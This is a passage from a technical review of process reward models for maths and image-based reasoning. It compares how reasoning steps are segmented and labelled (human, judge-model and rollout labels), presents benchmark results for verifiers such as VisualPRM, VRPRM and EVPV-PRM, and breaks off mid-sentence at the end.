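Liu and colleagues trained process reward models on steps cut this way and compared them with two existing ones, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM. They tested all of them with Best-of-N on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH500, using candidate answers from two models. Their Llama-based reward model did best in three of the four comparisons. During generation, they also used it to choose among the most likely next tokens whenever the generating model's confidence dropped below the threshold. This raised accuracy on MATH500 from 25.0% to 28.6% for one model and from 38.8% to 42.0% for the other. Math-Shepherd, used in the same way, reached 27.6% and 41.0%.

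Liu's team constructed their training data with less than 70% of the resources that ER-PRM or Math-Shepherd needed. Some of this saving came from sampling eight continuations per step, compared with 16 for ER-PRM, and from using one model rather than several, as Math-Shepherd did. The verifiers were also trained on different questions. The gains in accuracy and efficiency therefore cannot all be due to where the steps were divided.

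The method also has practical drawbacks. It needs the model's token probabilities, and Belkhiter and colleagues note that such methods often cut through equations. The point after "15 / 40 =" may be a good place to start a continuation, but a person cannot mark a step that ends there right or wrong. Another model would probably be uncertain at different points, so the same written answer could be divided differently depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

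Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, describe a variant that cuts at local dips in token probability instead of using one threshold. Their default method cuts at keywords that tend to open a new thought, which is faster but works only in the languages the keyword list covers. To shorten the reasoning of text-only models, they penalised answers for having more steps than others in the same group, with a heavier penalty for short steps.

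A model trained with the penalty averaged 21.07 steps, compared with 26.66 without it, but its answers were only slightly shorter, at 3,477 tokens instead of 3,513. Song and colleagues believe that the model learned to think more thoroughly within each step. It may also have learned to use fewer of the keywords, since the same list determined both the penalty and the step count. Either way, a boundary rule that works on ordinary text may divide a model's text differently once the rule is part of the training reward.

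### Same verifier, different boundaries

Liu's team ran one test that isolates the effect of scoring positions better than their main comparison does. They kept each verifier and the candidate answers the same and changed only the places where the verifier gave scores. The system then picked the best of 64 answers, judging each by its lowest score. The percentages of correct picks were:

| Verifier | Usual positions | Five random positions |
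|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama-based | 90.45 (low confidence) | 90.22 |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral-based | 85.82 (low confidence) | 86.96 |
| Math-Shepherd | 86.50 (line breaks) | 86.20 |
| ER-PRM | 88.70 (line breaks) | 87.71 |

No verifier changed by more than about 1.1 points, and the Mistral-based one did better with random positions than with the ones it had trained on. Carefully chosen boundaries therefore brought little or no benefit during scoring.

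Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Each problem came with ten answers, of which at most two were correct. They split the answers either at blank lines or at words that signal reflection, merging short pieces in the second case. Their own verifier picked a correct answer for 50.0% of the problems when the answers were split at blank lines and 53.3% when they were split at reflection words. For three other verifiers, the two methods differed by 3.4 points or less. Each of these differences amounts to at most one problem.

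The test was also unlikely to show a larger effect, because Yang's team normally judges an answer by the score of its last step, and that step ends in the same place however a program divides the text before it.

Both experiments moved the step boundaries after training, and both used text-only maths problems. To learn how boundaries affect training, researchers would need to divide one set of answers into steps in several ways, label each version by the same method and train a separate verifier on each. For vision-language models, the test should include answers that misread the image, because a boundary between two readings of an image may matter more than one between two lines of algebra.

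### Reasoning that corrects itself

Lightman's team stopped labeling each solution at the first wrong step. This is sensible if everything that follows depends on the error, but models that reason at length often go back and correct themselves. After calculating 37.5%, a model might write that the 2024 bar actually stops at 50, redo the subtraction and reach 25%. Labels that stop at the first error give a verifier no examples of such a recovery.

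Yang and colleagues tested three existing verifiers on two sets of maths solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model made mistakes and later corrected them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the first set as correct but 88% of the second. Skywork-PRM-7B dropped from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd from 79% to 27%. These drops may partly reflect accurate scoring of individual steps, since the solutions in the second set do contain wrong ones. The problem arises when a low score for a corrected mistake leads a system to reject the whole answer.

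Yang's team introduced two rules for labelling the steps after an error. Under "error propagation", a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. In the bar-chart example, the division 15 / 40 = 0.375 would be wrong because it uses the misread height. The later correction to 50 and the calculations that use it would be right.

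Other labellers have treated correct work on wrong inputs differently. In one VisualProcessBench problem, the model has to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. It chooses 54 and 32 and correctly adds them to get 86, but 53 and 42 would give a larger sum. The labellers marked the choice wrong and the addition right. A verifier trained under Yang's rules would mark the addition wrong and lose points on that step.

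Applying the rules takes some skill, because the labeller has to track which earlier results a step uses. Yang's team gave the task to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of a sample of its judgements and explanations, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A second verifier, trained on the same solutions without the labels after the first error, scored 78.0% on MATH500 when choosing among 64 answers, compared with 79.2% for the verifier trained on all the labels. On AIME 2024 it scored 20.0% against 23.3%, a difference of one problem. Adding more solutions to make up for the missing labels raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%. This suggests that labelling past the first error helps mainly by getting more training data from each solution.

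Step size also affects how corrections are labelled. If a step contains both a mistake and its correction, a single label has to cover both. This is more likely with steps of 500 tokens than with steps of one sentence. With short steps, "Wait, that's wrong" may be a step by itself, and the labeller has to look back to know what it refers to.

### Classifying the steps afterwards

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, let the model reason without a template, then split its text into steps at line breaks and the ends of sentences, discarding fragments shorter than ten characters. A small classifier then sorts the steps by function into four categories. A *plan* step states what the model intends to do, an *observe* step describes something in the image, a *deduce* step draws a conclusion from earlier steps, and *none* covers text that does not contribute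 to the reasoning.

The classifier learned from labels written by a larger proprietary model. It matched 91.9% of the labels in a held-out test set and 93% in a set labelled by people. Berger and colleagues use only the observations. A separate model locates the objects each observation mentions, and training rewards the vision-language model for attending to those parts of the image.

Classifying the steps gives a supervisor some of the benefits of a caption stage without requiring all the perception to come first. If the model returns to the chart halfway through its arithmetic, the classifier can still identify the new reading as an observation. But it cannot correct a badly placed step boundary. "The value went from 40 to 55, so it grew by 15" contains both an observation and a deduction, but it can have only one category. The length filter would also remove a conclusion as short as "So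 37.5%." This is harmless if a method uses only observations, but a verifier of the whole answer would need the conclusion.

Belkhiter and colleagues use 13 categories for text-only reasoning, including restating the problem, recalling a definition, exploring and verifying. They aim to recognise when a model has moved from working out an answer to checking one it already has. In solutions that ended correctly, the right answer appeared, on average, within the first third of the steps. On standard benchmarks, stopping the model after a shift in the mix of categories saved 20% to 50% of the tokens, with similar accuracy.

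It is hard to apply this many categories consistently. Belkhiter's team measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini on the same 1,000 steps agreed at 0.78. GPT-4o-mini agreed with GPT-4o at 0.60 and with the open model Mixtral-8x22B at only 0.39. Yoon and colleagues had two people sort 100 steps into just perception and reasoning, and the two sorters agreed at 0.82.

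A step can be categorized correctly and still be false. "The chart has two bars, 40 for 2023 and 55 for 2024" is an observation even if the second bar is not at 55, so a verifier still has to check it against the image.

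## How are separate steps labelled and used to train a verifier?

A process reward model learns to score reasoning steps by training on steps labelled right or wrong. The labels come from people, from another model acting as a judge, or from rollouts, which are sampled completions of a partly written solution. Developers of verifiers for image questions mostly use rollouts, because these need only a known final answer and a lot of computing time. A rollout label records whether a model can still reach the right answer after a given step. This can differ from whether the step is correct, which causes labelling errors.

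### People and judges

Human labels are usually the most trustworthy. Wang and colleagues hired 13 people with at least a university education to label the steps in VisualProcessBench, their test set. The labellers saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the solution, and could skip questions they did not understand. The researchers checked about 10% of each batch and sent back any batch with errors.

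Labelling the 26,950 steps took 39 person-days at about $37 each, or roughly 5 cents per step. At the same rate, labelling the approximately 2 million steps in VisualPRM's training set would take around 2,900 person-days and cost about $107,000.

A faster method is to have a judge model read the question and the solution and decide whether each step is correct. But Wang's team read the judgements of open vision-language models and found that many approve almost everything. *ViLBench* (2025) tested general vision-language models as scorers of whole answers and single steps, and found that a more capable model isn't always a better judge.

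### Labels from rollouts

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled the steps of text-only maths solutions without people or a judge. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, a model called the completer takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times. A program then compares each final answer with the known one. The score of step $i$ is

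$$mc_i = \frac{\text{rollouts from step } i \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{\text{rollouts sampled from step } i}$$

Suppose a solution to the bar-chart question starts by correctly reading the bars as 40 and 50, and 14 of 16 rollouts from there reach 25%. That step scores 14/16, or 0.875. If the solution instead reads the second bar as 55, most rollouts will reach 37.5%. If only one of the 16 corrects the misreading and reaches 25%, the step scores 1/16, or 0.0625.

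A soft label uses this score directly, while a hard label turns it into right or wrong. The Math-Shepherd team counted a step as right if at least one rollout succeeded, and checked this rule on 160 steps they had labelled by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell when they sampled more rollouts, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled right.

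Math-Shepherd labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems, using eight rollouts per step, and trained a separate verifier on each set. The competition verifier then chose among 256 answers to each problem in MATH500. With answers from DeepSeek-67B, its choice was correct 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for a verifier trained on outcomes and 45.4% for majority voting, which picks the most common answer.

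### Building VisualPRM

VisualPRM applied the same method to images. It sampled four solutions to each question from the InternVL2.5 family of open models and ran 16 rollouts from every step, again counting a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeded. The resulting dataset has about 400,000 solutions with 2 million labelled steps, about 10% of them labelled as incorrect. At 16 rollouts per step, this required around 32 million completions.

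They then trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on these labels, formatted as a chat. The first message contains the image, the question and the first step, and the model learns to reply with a plus or minus sign. Each later message adds one step, which the model judges in the context of everything before it.

After VisualPRM is trained, a program puts a plus sign in every reply position and reads the probability the model gives it. This produces all the step scores in a single pass, without VisualPRM having to write its replies. When VisualPRM chose among eight answers, averaging the step scores gave an overall accuracy of about 41%, compared with 40.4% for using the lowest step score and 35.9% for the highest. Using the highest score works poorly because most answers, including wrong ones, have an early step that scores close to 1.

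*MM-PRM* (2025) instead uses a tree search to choose where to run rollouts, including a binary search for the first error. In an eight-step solution, for example, the program might first test step 4. If rollouts from there succeed, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. This can locate the error in three tests instead of eight. The search assumes that rollouts fail once the solution contains an error, so a completer that repairs mistakes can send it to the wrong half.

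This method produced about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 school maths problems with images. The model that wrote the solutions had learned to put each step between tags.

### How often does a wrong step pass?

The rule that one success is enough makes it easy to calculate how often a wrong step gets a "correct" label. Let $p$ be the chance that a rollout from a wrong step still reaches the right answer. All 16 rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^{16}$, so the step passes with probability

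$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

| Chance of success per rollout | Chance that the wrong step passes |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 |

Even if the completer recovers from an error only one time in twenty, the error is therefore labelled correct more than half the time. The last row shows the result of random guessing on a question with four options, but rollouts are not usually random guesses. Zhang's experiments with mirrored photographs showed that models tend to follow a relation they have already written, even when the image contradicts it. A wrong step that states a definite false value may therefore have a low $p$, while a vague one leaves more room for recovery.

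The calculation also explains why more rollouts made the Math-Shepherd labels less accurate. With $p = 0.05$, a wrong step passes 19% of the time with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. Extra rollouts make the score more precise, but they also make a wrong step more likely to pass, because a single success is enough.

A later version of the VisualPRM data contains 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million steps, of which only 3.57% are labelled "wrong", according to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In VisualProcessBench, people marked 32% of the non-neutral steps wrong. A labelling rule that lets many wrong steps pass would contribute to this gap, but the gap does not measure the labelling error, because the benchmark has different questions and its solutions were written by different models.

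### Why stricter rules did worse

Requiring more than one successful rollout lets fewer wrong steps pass, but it made the verifier worse in every test on image questions. The table shows the chance that a wrong step passes when $p = 0.05$, followed by the resulting verifiers' scores on VisualProcessBench. Li's team trained verifiers from two base models.

| Successes needed, out of 16 | Wrong step passes | VisualPRM | Li, InternVL2.5-8B | Li, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
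|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 62.0 | 65.12 | 65.57 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 61.0 | 64.26 | 65.27 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 60.7 | 63.02 | 62.72 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 60.2 | – | – |

The VisualPRM figure for two successes assumes that a threshold printed as 0.625 should be 0.0625, as its place in the list suggests.

The likely reason is that a low score can mean either that the step is wrong or that it is correct but the question is too hard for the completer. If rollouts from a correct step succeed only 5% of the time, the one-success rule labels it wrong with probability 0.44. Requiring two successes raises this to 0.81, and requiring three raises it to 0.96. Most steps are correct, so a stricter rule can easily mislabel more correct steps than it catches wrong ones.

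For example, the solution about the date in a scanned letter opens with a harmless statement that it will find the date, but only one of the 16 rollouts from that point succeeded. The one-success rule labels this step correct, but any stricter rule would label it wrong.

Soft labels avoid the need to choose a threshold, but the evidence on them is mixed. Li and colleagues found that soft labels lowered the InternVL-based verifier's score from 65.12 to 61.54. They think the verifier was learning the random variation in the scores. The Math-Shepherd team found no substantial difference between hard and soft labels. *MM-PRM*, by contrast, recommends soft labels because a sound step in a hard or visually complex problem may have a low score, and a fixed threshold would misrepresent it. The studies differ in their questions, their models and how they chose which steps to label, so it is unclear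 which difference explains the conflicting results.

Leaving out doubtful examples seems to work better than relabelling them. Li's team ranked solutions by

$$\big(q(1-q) + 0.05\big)\,R$$

where $q$ is the share of steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average rollout score of those steps. The formula favours solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels rest on many successful rollouts. Suppose three of five steps count as correct, with an average score of 0.8. The solution gets $(0.24 + 0.05) \times 0.8 = 0.232$. A solution with only correct steps and an average of 0.95 gets 0.0475.

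Only 7.67% of the solutions in the dataset contain both kinds of step. The InternVL-based verifier scored 65.46 when trained on the top-ranked 10% of solutions, compared with 65.12 on all the data and 62.86 on a random 10%. The Qwen-based verifier needed the top 25% to match its full-data score.

### People, judges and rollouts compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the three kinds of label on text-only maths by training similar verifiers on each kind and giving them two tests. In Best-of-8, the verifier chooses one of eight solutions, and only that solution's final answer counts. In ProcessBench, the verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench score combines the verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones.

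| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Zhang's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them. The cleanest comparison is between the judge and the second set of rollouts, because both labelled the same solutions. The verifier trained on the judge's labels was better at finding errors but slightly worse at selecting answers. In Best-of-8, none of the four verifiers beat majority voting, which scored 66.2.

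The rollout-trained verifier did especially badly on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, where it accepted only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the judge-trained verifier. One would expect this if completers often fail on hard problems, causing sound steps to be labelled "wrong".

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found direct evidence of this. They ran rollouts on the 3,400 human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench and compared the first error estimated from the rollouts with the one people had marked. When the completer rarely solved a question, the estimate tended to be too early, because the completer failed even after correct steps. The estimate was too late when the completer repaired the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. For the stronger of the two models shown in detail, these late estimates were concentrated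 on questions it usually solved.

Different completers can thus give the same step different labels, though its correctness has not changed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this dependence as the basic weakness of rollout labels and corrects for cases where the completer fixes its own mistakes. Better completers label fewer good steps as wrong, but they also correct themselves more often, which can raise $p$ and cause more bad steps to be labelled correct.

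Ding's team adjusted for the completer's ability by dividing a step's score by the share of attempts in which the completer solves the whole question, and capped the result at 1. If the completer solves a question 40% of the time and a step scores 0.3, the adjusted label is 0.75. They applied this to steps at or shortly before the apparent first error, where mistakes in locating the error are most common. With further filtering, labels from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters raised a verifier's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

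### Combining rollouts with a judge

Zhang's team also tried keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and a judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A verifier trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

A judge helps because it can reject a wrong step that passes the rollout test. If wrong steps pass the rollout test 56% of the time and a judge independently misses half of them, only 28% will pass both tests. The real benefit is probably smaller, since an error subtle enough for a judge to miss may also be easy to recover from in a rollout.

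The final verifiers were trained on a larger filtered set. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the much larger model that had served as the judge, scored 61.2. OpenAI's o1-mini, used directly as a judge, scored 87.9.

Zhang and colleagues still recommend counting a step as correct after a single success. They tried every threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as the threshold rose. Filtering removes disputed solutions from the training data, whereas a stricter threshold labels more steps as wrong.

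Judge models can also verify steps directly, without training a verifier. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) uses several existing models, each specialised in a different kind of evidence, and tests whether they can reach a stable agreement about a step. This needs no training labels, but the verdict depends entirely on how well those models judge.

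### Choosing among answers to image questions

VisualPRM clearly improved results when it chose among answers from other models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, mostly of maths. With a single answer per question, InternVL2.5-8B scored 32.8. The table shows how its score changed as it wrote more answers. The outcome scorer was trained on almost the same data as VisualPRM, but with one label per solution.

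| Answers per question | Majority voting | Outcome scorer | VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| 32 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| 128 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 44.0 |

Using VisualPRM to choose among eight answers raised the score by 8.4 points over a single answer. Majority voting, which needs no trained verifier, raised it by 6.0 points. VisualPRM's step scores added 2.4 points over voting and 1.5 over the outcome scorer. This advantage grew with the number of answers, as VisualPRM kept improving while the other two methods levelled off.

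Choosing randomly among the eight answers scored 33.0, and using InternVL2.5-8B as its own judge scored 33.2, so the untrained judge barely improved on random choice. VisualPRM also helped stronger models, though by less, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 41.4 to 45.1 and InternVL2.5-78B from 46.0 to 51.9.

The MM-PRM verifier brought similar gains when choosing among 16 answers from the model that had written its training solutions. Accuracy rose from 33.92% to 42.80% on new problems of the kind it had trained on, from 62.93% to 67.60% on MathVista, and from 15.41% to 24.00% on OlympiadBench. The verifier also worked on answers from models whose solutions it had not trained on.

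*ViLBench* reports a smaller benefit. Its 3-billion-parameter verifier was trained on 73,600 examples of step rewards and then used to choose among answers from OpenAI's o1. Accuracy was 3.3% higher on average than with a standard chain of thought, and the training accounted for at most 2.5%. In the paper's wider tests, scoring steps worked better than scoring outcomes on some tasks and worse on others.

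These results don't directly show that a verifier can find wrong steps. Best-of-N rewards any solution with a correct final answer, including the one that misreads the bars as 20 and 25 but still gets 25%. A verifier that gives a low rating to such a solution may even get a lower best-of-N score.

Zhang's team tested existing text-only verifiers on solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step. Math-Shepherd's verifier located the error 13.9% of the time, and every verifier except the team's own two was below 50%. Four of the verifiers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they behaved much like outcome scorers even though they scored every step.

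The labelling method also affects how to combine step scores. A rollout-trained score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so the last score already reflects the whole solution. Zhang's team found that using the last score worked better for such verifiers than multiplying all the scores or taking the lowest, but that both alternatives worked better than the last score for verifiers trained on labels from people or a judge. The VisualPRM team compared averages, minimums and maximums, but did not test the last score.

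### Finding wrong steps in VisualProcessBench

VisualProcessBench directly tests how well a verifier judges individual steps. It contains 2,866 solutions written by several leading models of early 2025 and earlier, and the verifier has to find every wrong step instead of stopping at the first. Verifiers are scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Each F1 score falls when the verifier misses steps of that kind or wrongly labels other steps as that kind, so a verifier cannot do well by approving everything.

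A verifier that marked every step correct would get an F1 of about 81 for correct steps and 0 for incorrect ones, an average of about 41. Random guessing scores 50. InternVL2.5-8B came close to marking every step correct, with an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect ones, an average of 48.0. VisualPRM scored 62.0, slightly above GPT-4o at 60.3 and about level with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 62.3.

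Newer verifiers have improved on this. The best result here comes from Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, whose current version includes comparisons with work from 2026:

| Verifier or model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, without verifier training | 42.48 |
| VisualPRM, tested again | 62.18 |
| Athena-PRM | 65.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.13 |
| EVPV-PRM | 67.46 |
| VRPRM | 69.18 |

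EVPV-PRM, from *Grounding the Score* (2026), checks the visual facts that a step relies on. Athena-PRM keeps only the labels that a weak and a strong completer agree on. It leads on three of the benchmark's five parts, but VRPRM leads overall because it does better on the two largest parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the strongest general model in the table, but it is no longer current, so a newer general model might score higher than the specialised verifiers.

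The scores also depend on the probability cut-off for counting a step as correct. VisualPRM's official setting requires a probability of at least 0.85, whereas EVPV-PRM uses 0.5. A high cut-off makes sense for a verifier trained almost entirely on steps labelled correct, since it will tend to assign high probabilities.

### Verifiers that reason before scoring

VisualPRM scores each step without writing any analysis. VRPRM first writes a short analysis of the image and the whole solution, including which steps depend on earlier ones and where the first serious error might be. It then labels each step 1 or 0 in order, based on the analysis and its previous judgements. Writing one analysis for the whole solution takes less compute than reasoning about every step separately.

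Chen's team trained VRPRM in two stages, using rollout scores from the VisualPRM data. They labelled a step wrong if its score was 0.125 or lower and correct if it was 0.75 or higher. Steps in between received no label. In the first stage, a stronger general model, Kimi-K2.6, examined each solution and wrote the reasoning that VRPRM would learn to imitate. The researchers kept an example only if Kimi's judgements matched all the rollout labels. This stage used 1,378 solutions with about 5,500 labelled steps.

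Kimi passed the matching check on 82.8% of the solutions with only correct steps, but on just 46.8% of those with at least one wrong step, even with retries and access to the correct answer. Some failures were due to formatting. The rest suggest that judges and rollouts often disagree about solutions that contain errors.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on 40,000 further solutions with no written reasoning. The verifier wrote its own analysis and earned a reward mainly for matching the step labels. This raised its score from 66.77 to 69.18. Continuing to train it on the labels without reinforcement learning lowered the score to 61.22.

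Without the written analysis, the final VRPRM scored 65.47, which is 3.71 points lower. Some of this difference may come from the format, because that version had to output all the step scores at once instead of scoring the steps one by one. VRPRM took about 2.1 seconds per solution with the analysis and 0.55 without it, compared with 0.4 for VisualPRM.

Reasoning does not help a model that has not learned to verify. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from which Chen's team built VRPRM, scored 42.48 when it reasoned and judged the steps in the same way as VRPRM. A model that marked every step correct would score about the same.

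VRPRM improves answer selection much more than its lead on VisualProcessBench would suggest. By choosing among eight answers, it raised InternVL2.5-8B's average on six benchmarks from 36.90 to 58.67, while VisualPRM reached only 43.02. This may be because VRPRM solves the question in its analysis and then favours solutions that agree with its own answer. VRPRM is based on a newer model than InternVL2.5-8B, and Chen's results do not show how well that newer model answers the same questions by itself.

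Its training may encourage this habit, because the training prompts included the correct answer and VRPRM could learn to check whether a solution was heading towards it. Chen and colleagues withheld the answer during testing, so VRPRM was left to work it out from the image. If it misread the 2024 bar as 55, it might reject a solution that correctly gives 50.

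## Can a verifier tell a misread image from a faulty inference?

A verifier can tell a misread image from a faulty inference if it checks descriptions against the image and inferences against the text before them. Methods that separate these checks usually find more errors or produce more accurate models, though often by only a few points. Checking descriptions is harder because the checker is usually another vision-language model, which may also misread the image.

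When the model misreads the 2024 bar as 55, a "wrong" mark on its final answer of 37.5%, or on the division, does not show which ability failed. If the template has a separate description stage, a verifier can ask whether the description matches the image and whether the reasoning follows from the description:

| Answer | Description, checked against the image | Reasoning, checked against the description | Final answer |
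|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50, so 10 / 40 = 25% | True | Valid | Right |
| 40 and 55, so 15 / 40 = 37.5% | False | Valid | Wrong |
| 40 and 50, so 10 / 50 = 20% | True | Invalid | Wrong |
| 20 and 25, so 5 / 20 = 25% | False | Valid | Right |

Misreading a bar in a chart and dividing incorrectly can both lead to wrong answers, but the first calls for better perception and the second for better reasoning. If the model misreads both bars and still gets the correct answer of 25%, only checking its description against the image reveals the error. Checking its reasoning against the description does not require the image, so a text-only model can do it.

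### Checking a description against the image

*Grounding the Score* points out that a low step score may mean either that the step is wrong or that the verifier misread the image. High scores can mislead in the same way. In one example, VisualPRM approved a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that was not in the picture. The paper's method, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), is designed to measure how reliable a solution's visual claims are before using the step scores.

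The model that writes the solution also states the visual fact behind each step, such as "the 2024 bar is at 50", or marks the step as needing none. Separately, an extractor model looks at the image once and lists facts in a fixed format. They cover numbers, relations such as "perpendicular", and the way the parts of a figure fit together. A program compares the two lists and gives each claim a support score $p$, which is near 1 if the extractor confidently lists the same fact and 0 if no listed fact supports the claim. For $M$ claims, the reliability of the solution is

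$$r = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_M)^{1/M}$$

with a tiny constant added to each $p$. A single unsupported claim is enough to bring $r$ close to zero. The reliability then determines a multiplier,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(r - 0.5)}}$$

which scales the score of every step that relies on the image. Step scores run from −1 to 1, so a small multiplier moves them towards neutral. Steps that do not rely on the image keep their scores.

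Suppose the model reads the 2024 bar as 70 and the extractor lists it as 50. The multiplier falls to about 0.007, which brings the description's score close to zero. The division keeps its score, as it should if it is valid for the numbers given. This removes undeserved approval of the misreading, but if the verifier had correctly given the description a low score, the multiplier would have raised that score to neutral.

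The method would miss the original misreading. The program accepts a number if the extracted value is within 15% of it, and the gap between 55 and 50 is only 9% of 55. Some tolerance is reasonable when a model has to estimate unlabelled bars, but here it hides an error that changes the answer from 25% to 37.5%.

The extractor and the step verifier, EVPV-PRM, are both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The extractor learned from 26,454 questions for which a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, had listed the important facts with the correct solution in view. The verifier learned from 19,490 solutions in the VisualPRM data. *Grounding the Score* reports these results on VisualProcessBench, the human-labelled test of finding wrong steps:

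| What the verifier received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.46 |
| Image and an ordinary caption | 63.38 |
| Image only | 62.11 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.82 |
| Extracted facts only | 54.93 |

Without the list of facts, the verifier scored about the same as VisualPRM (62.0), so the list seems to account for nearly all of the verifier's lead.

Attaching EVPV also made general models better judges. Qwen3-VL-235B improved from 58.51 to 65.45, Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 57.19 to 59.99 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.13 to 68.64. These gains probably come more from the extracted facts, which the judges received as evidence, than from the multiplier, because the benchmark counts only whether the judge approves or rejects a step, and multiplying a score by a positive number cannot turn approval into rejection.

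The multiplier can matter when a system ranks whole answers. When choosing among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B, EVPV-PRM reached 76.3% on MathVista, compared with 68.5% for VisualPRM. But on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, EVPV-PRM reached 29.5%, compared with 35.8% for VisualPRM. With answers from the larger InternVL2.5-38B, EVPV-PRM beat VisualPRM on all six benchmarks.

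Sharma and colleagues select captions for self-training with PerceptEval, a check that takes less compute. One program extracts any text in the image, and another measures how close the caption is to that text in meaning. A separate image-matching model, FG-CLIP, scores how well the caption fits the image. If text covers a share $c$ of the image, the caption's text score must reach $c$ times the maximum text threshold, and its image score must reach $1 - c$ times the maximum image threshold.

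The model first trains on answers with an accepted caption and a correct conclusion, until its validation accuracy levels off. Answers with an accepted caption but a wrong conclusion count as reasoning failures. For these, the model reasons again from its own caption, and the new answer is added to the training data if it is correct. This second stage raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.9% on language questions and from 69.5% to 72.7% on commonsense questions. Mixing in the reasoning failures from the start gave only 57.3% and 65.1%. With the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, the full method beat the earlier self-training method STaR by 1.8 to 4.4 points across four subjects.

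Both parts of the PerceptEval check improve accuracy. Using only the text comparison lowered accuracy on commonsense questions to 60.4%, and using only the picture comparison lowered it to 56.9% on language questions, where the images contain a lot of writing. But both comparisons score the similarity of whole captions, so changing "50" to "55" in a caption would probably barely affect the scores. On a chart where text covers 10% of the image, the text threshold is also only a tenth of its maximum. PerceptEval is therefore better suited to catching invented objects and missing text than to catching a misread bar.

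### Checking whether a description is enough

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) checks a model's description of an image by hiding the image. The prompt template asks for a description that contains everything needed to answer the question, followed by reasoning and an answer. During training, the model first answers with the image, then answers again using only the question and its own description. The description earns a reward if the second answer is correct.

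The training program calculates a separate advantage for each of the two rewards and weights the advantages equally. Adding the rewards together would make it harder to tell whether the description or the later reasoning had succeeded. The method needs no outside judge, but 20 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

A description that gives the bars as 40 and 55 would lead to an answer of 37.5% and receive no reward. One that gives them as 20 and 25 would receive the full reward because it leads to the correct answer, 25%. A description that just stated the answer would also receive the full reward. The test shows only that the model can get the right answer from a description, though Li's team calls a description that passes "faithful".

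Li and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 questions and compared them with versions trained on the same questions with a reward only for the final answer. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and description rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

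Most of the improvement in the two Qwen models came from rewarding answers. In MiMo-VL-7B, the description reward accounted for more than half of the improvement, partly because of a rise from 33.5 to 44.6 on a test of estimating numbers from images. On OmniSpatial, a set of spatial questions, the description reward raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 31.1 to 44.2 but MiMo's only from 40.4 to 42.7.

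### Separating the two without a description stage

Perception and reasoning can also alternate throughout an answer. Yoon and colleagues separate them in ordinary step-by-step text by asking how much each step depends on the image. Their measure for step $h_k$ is

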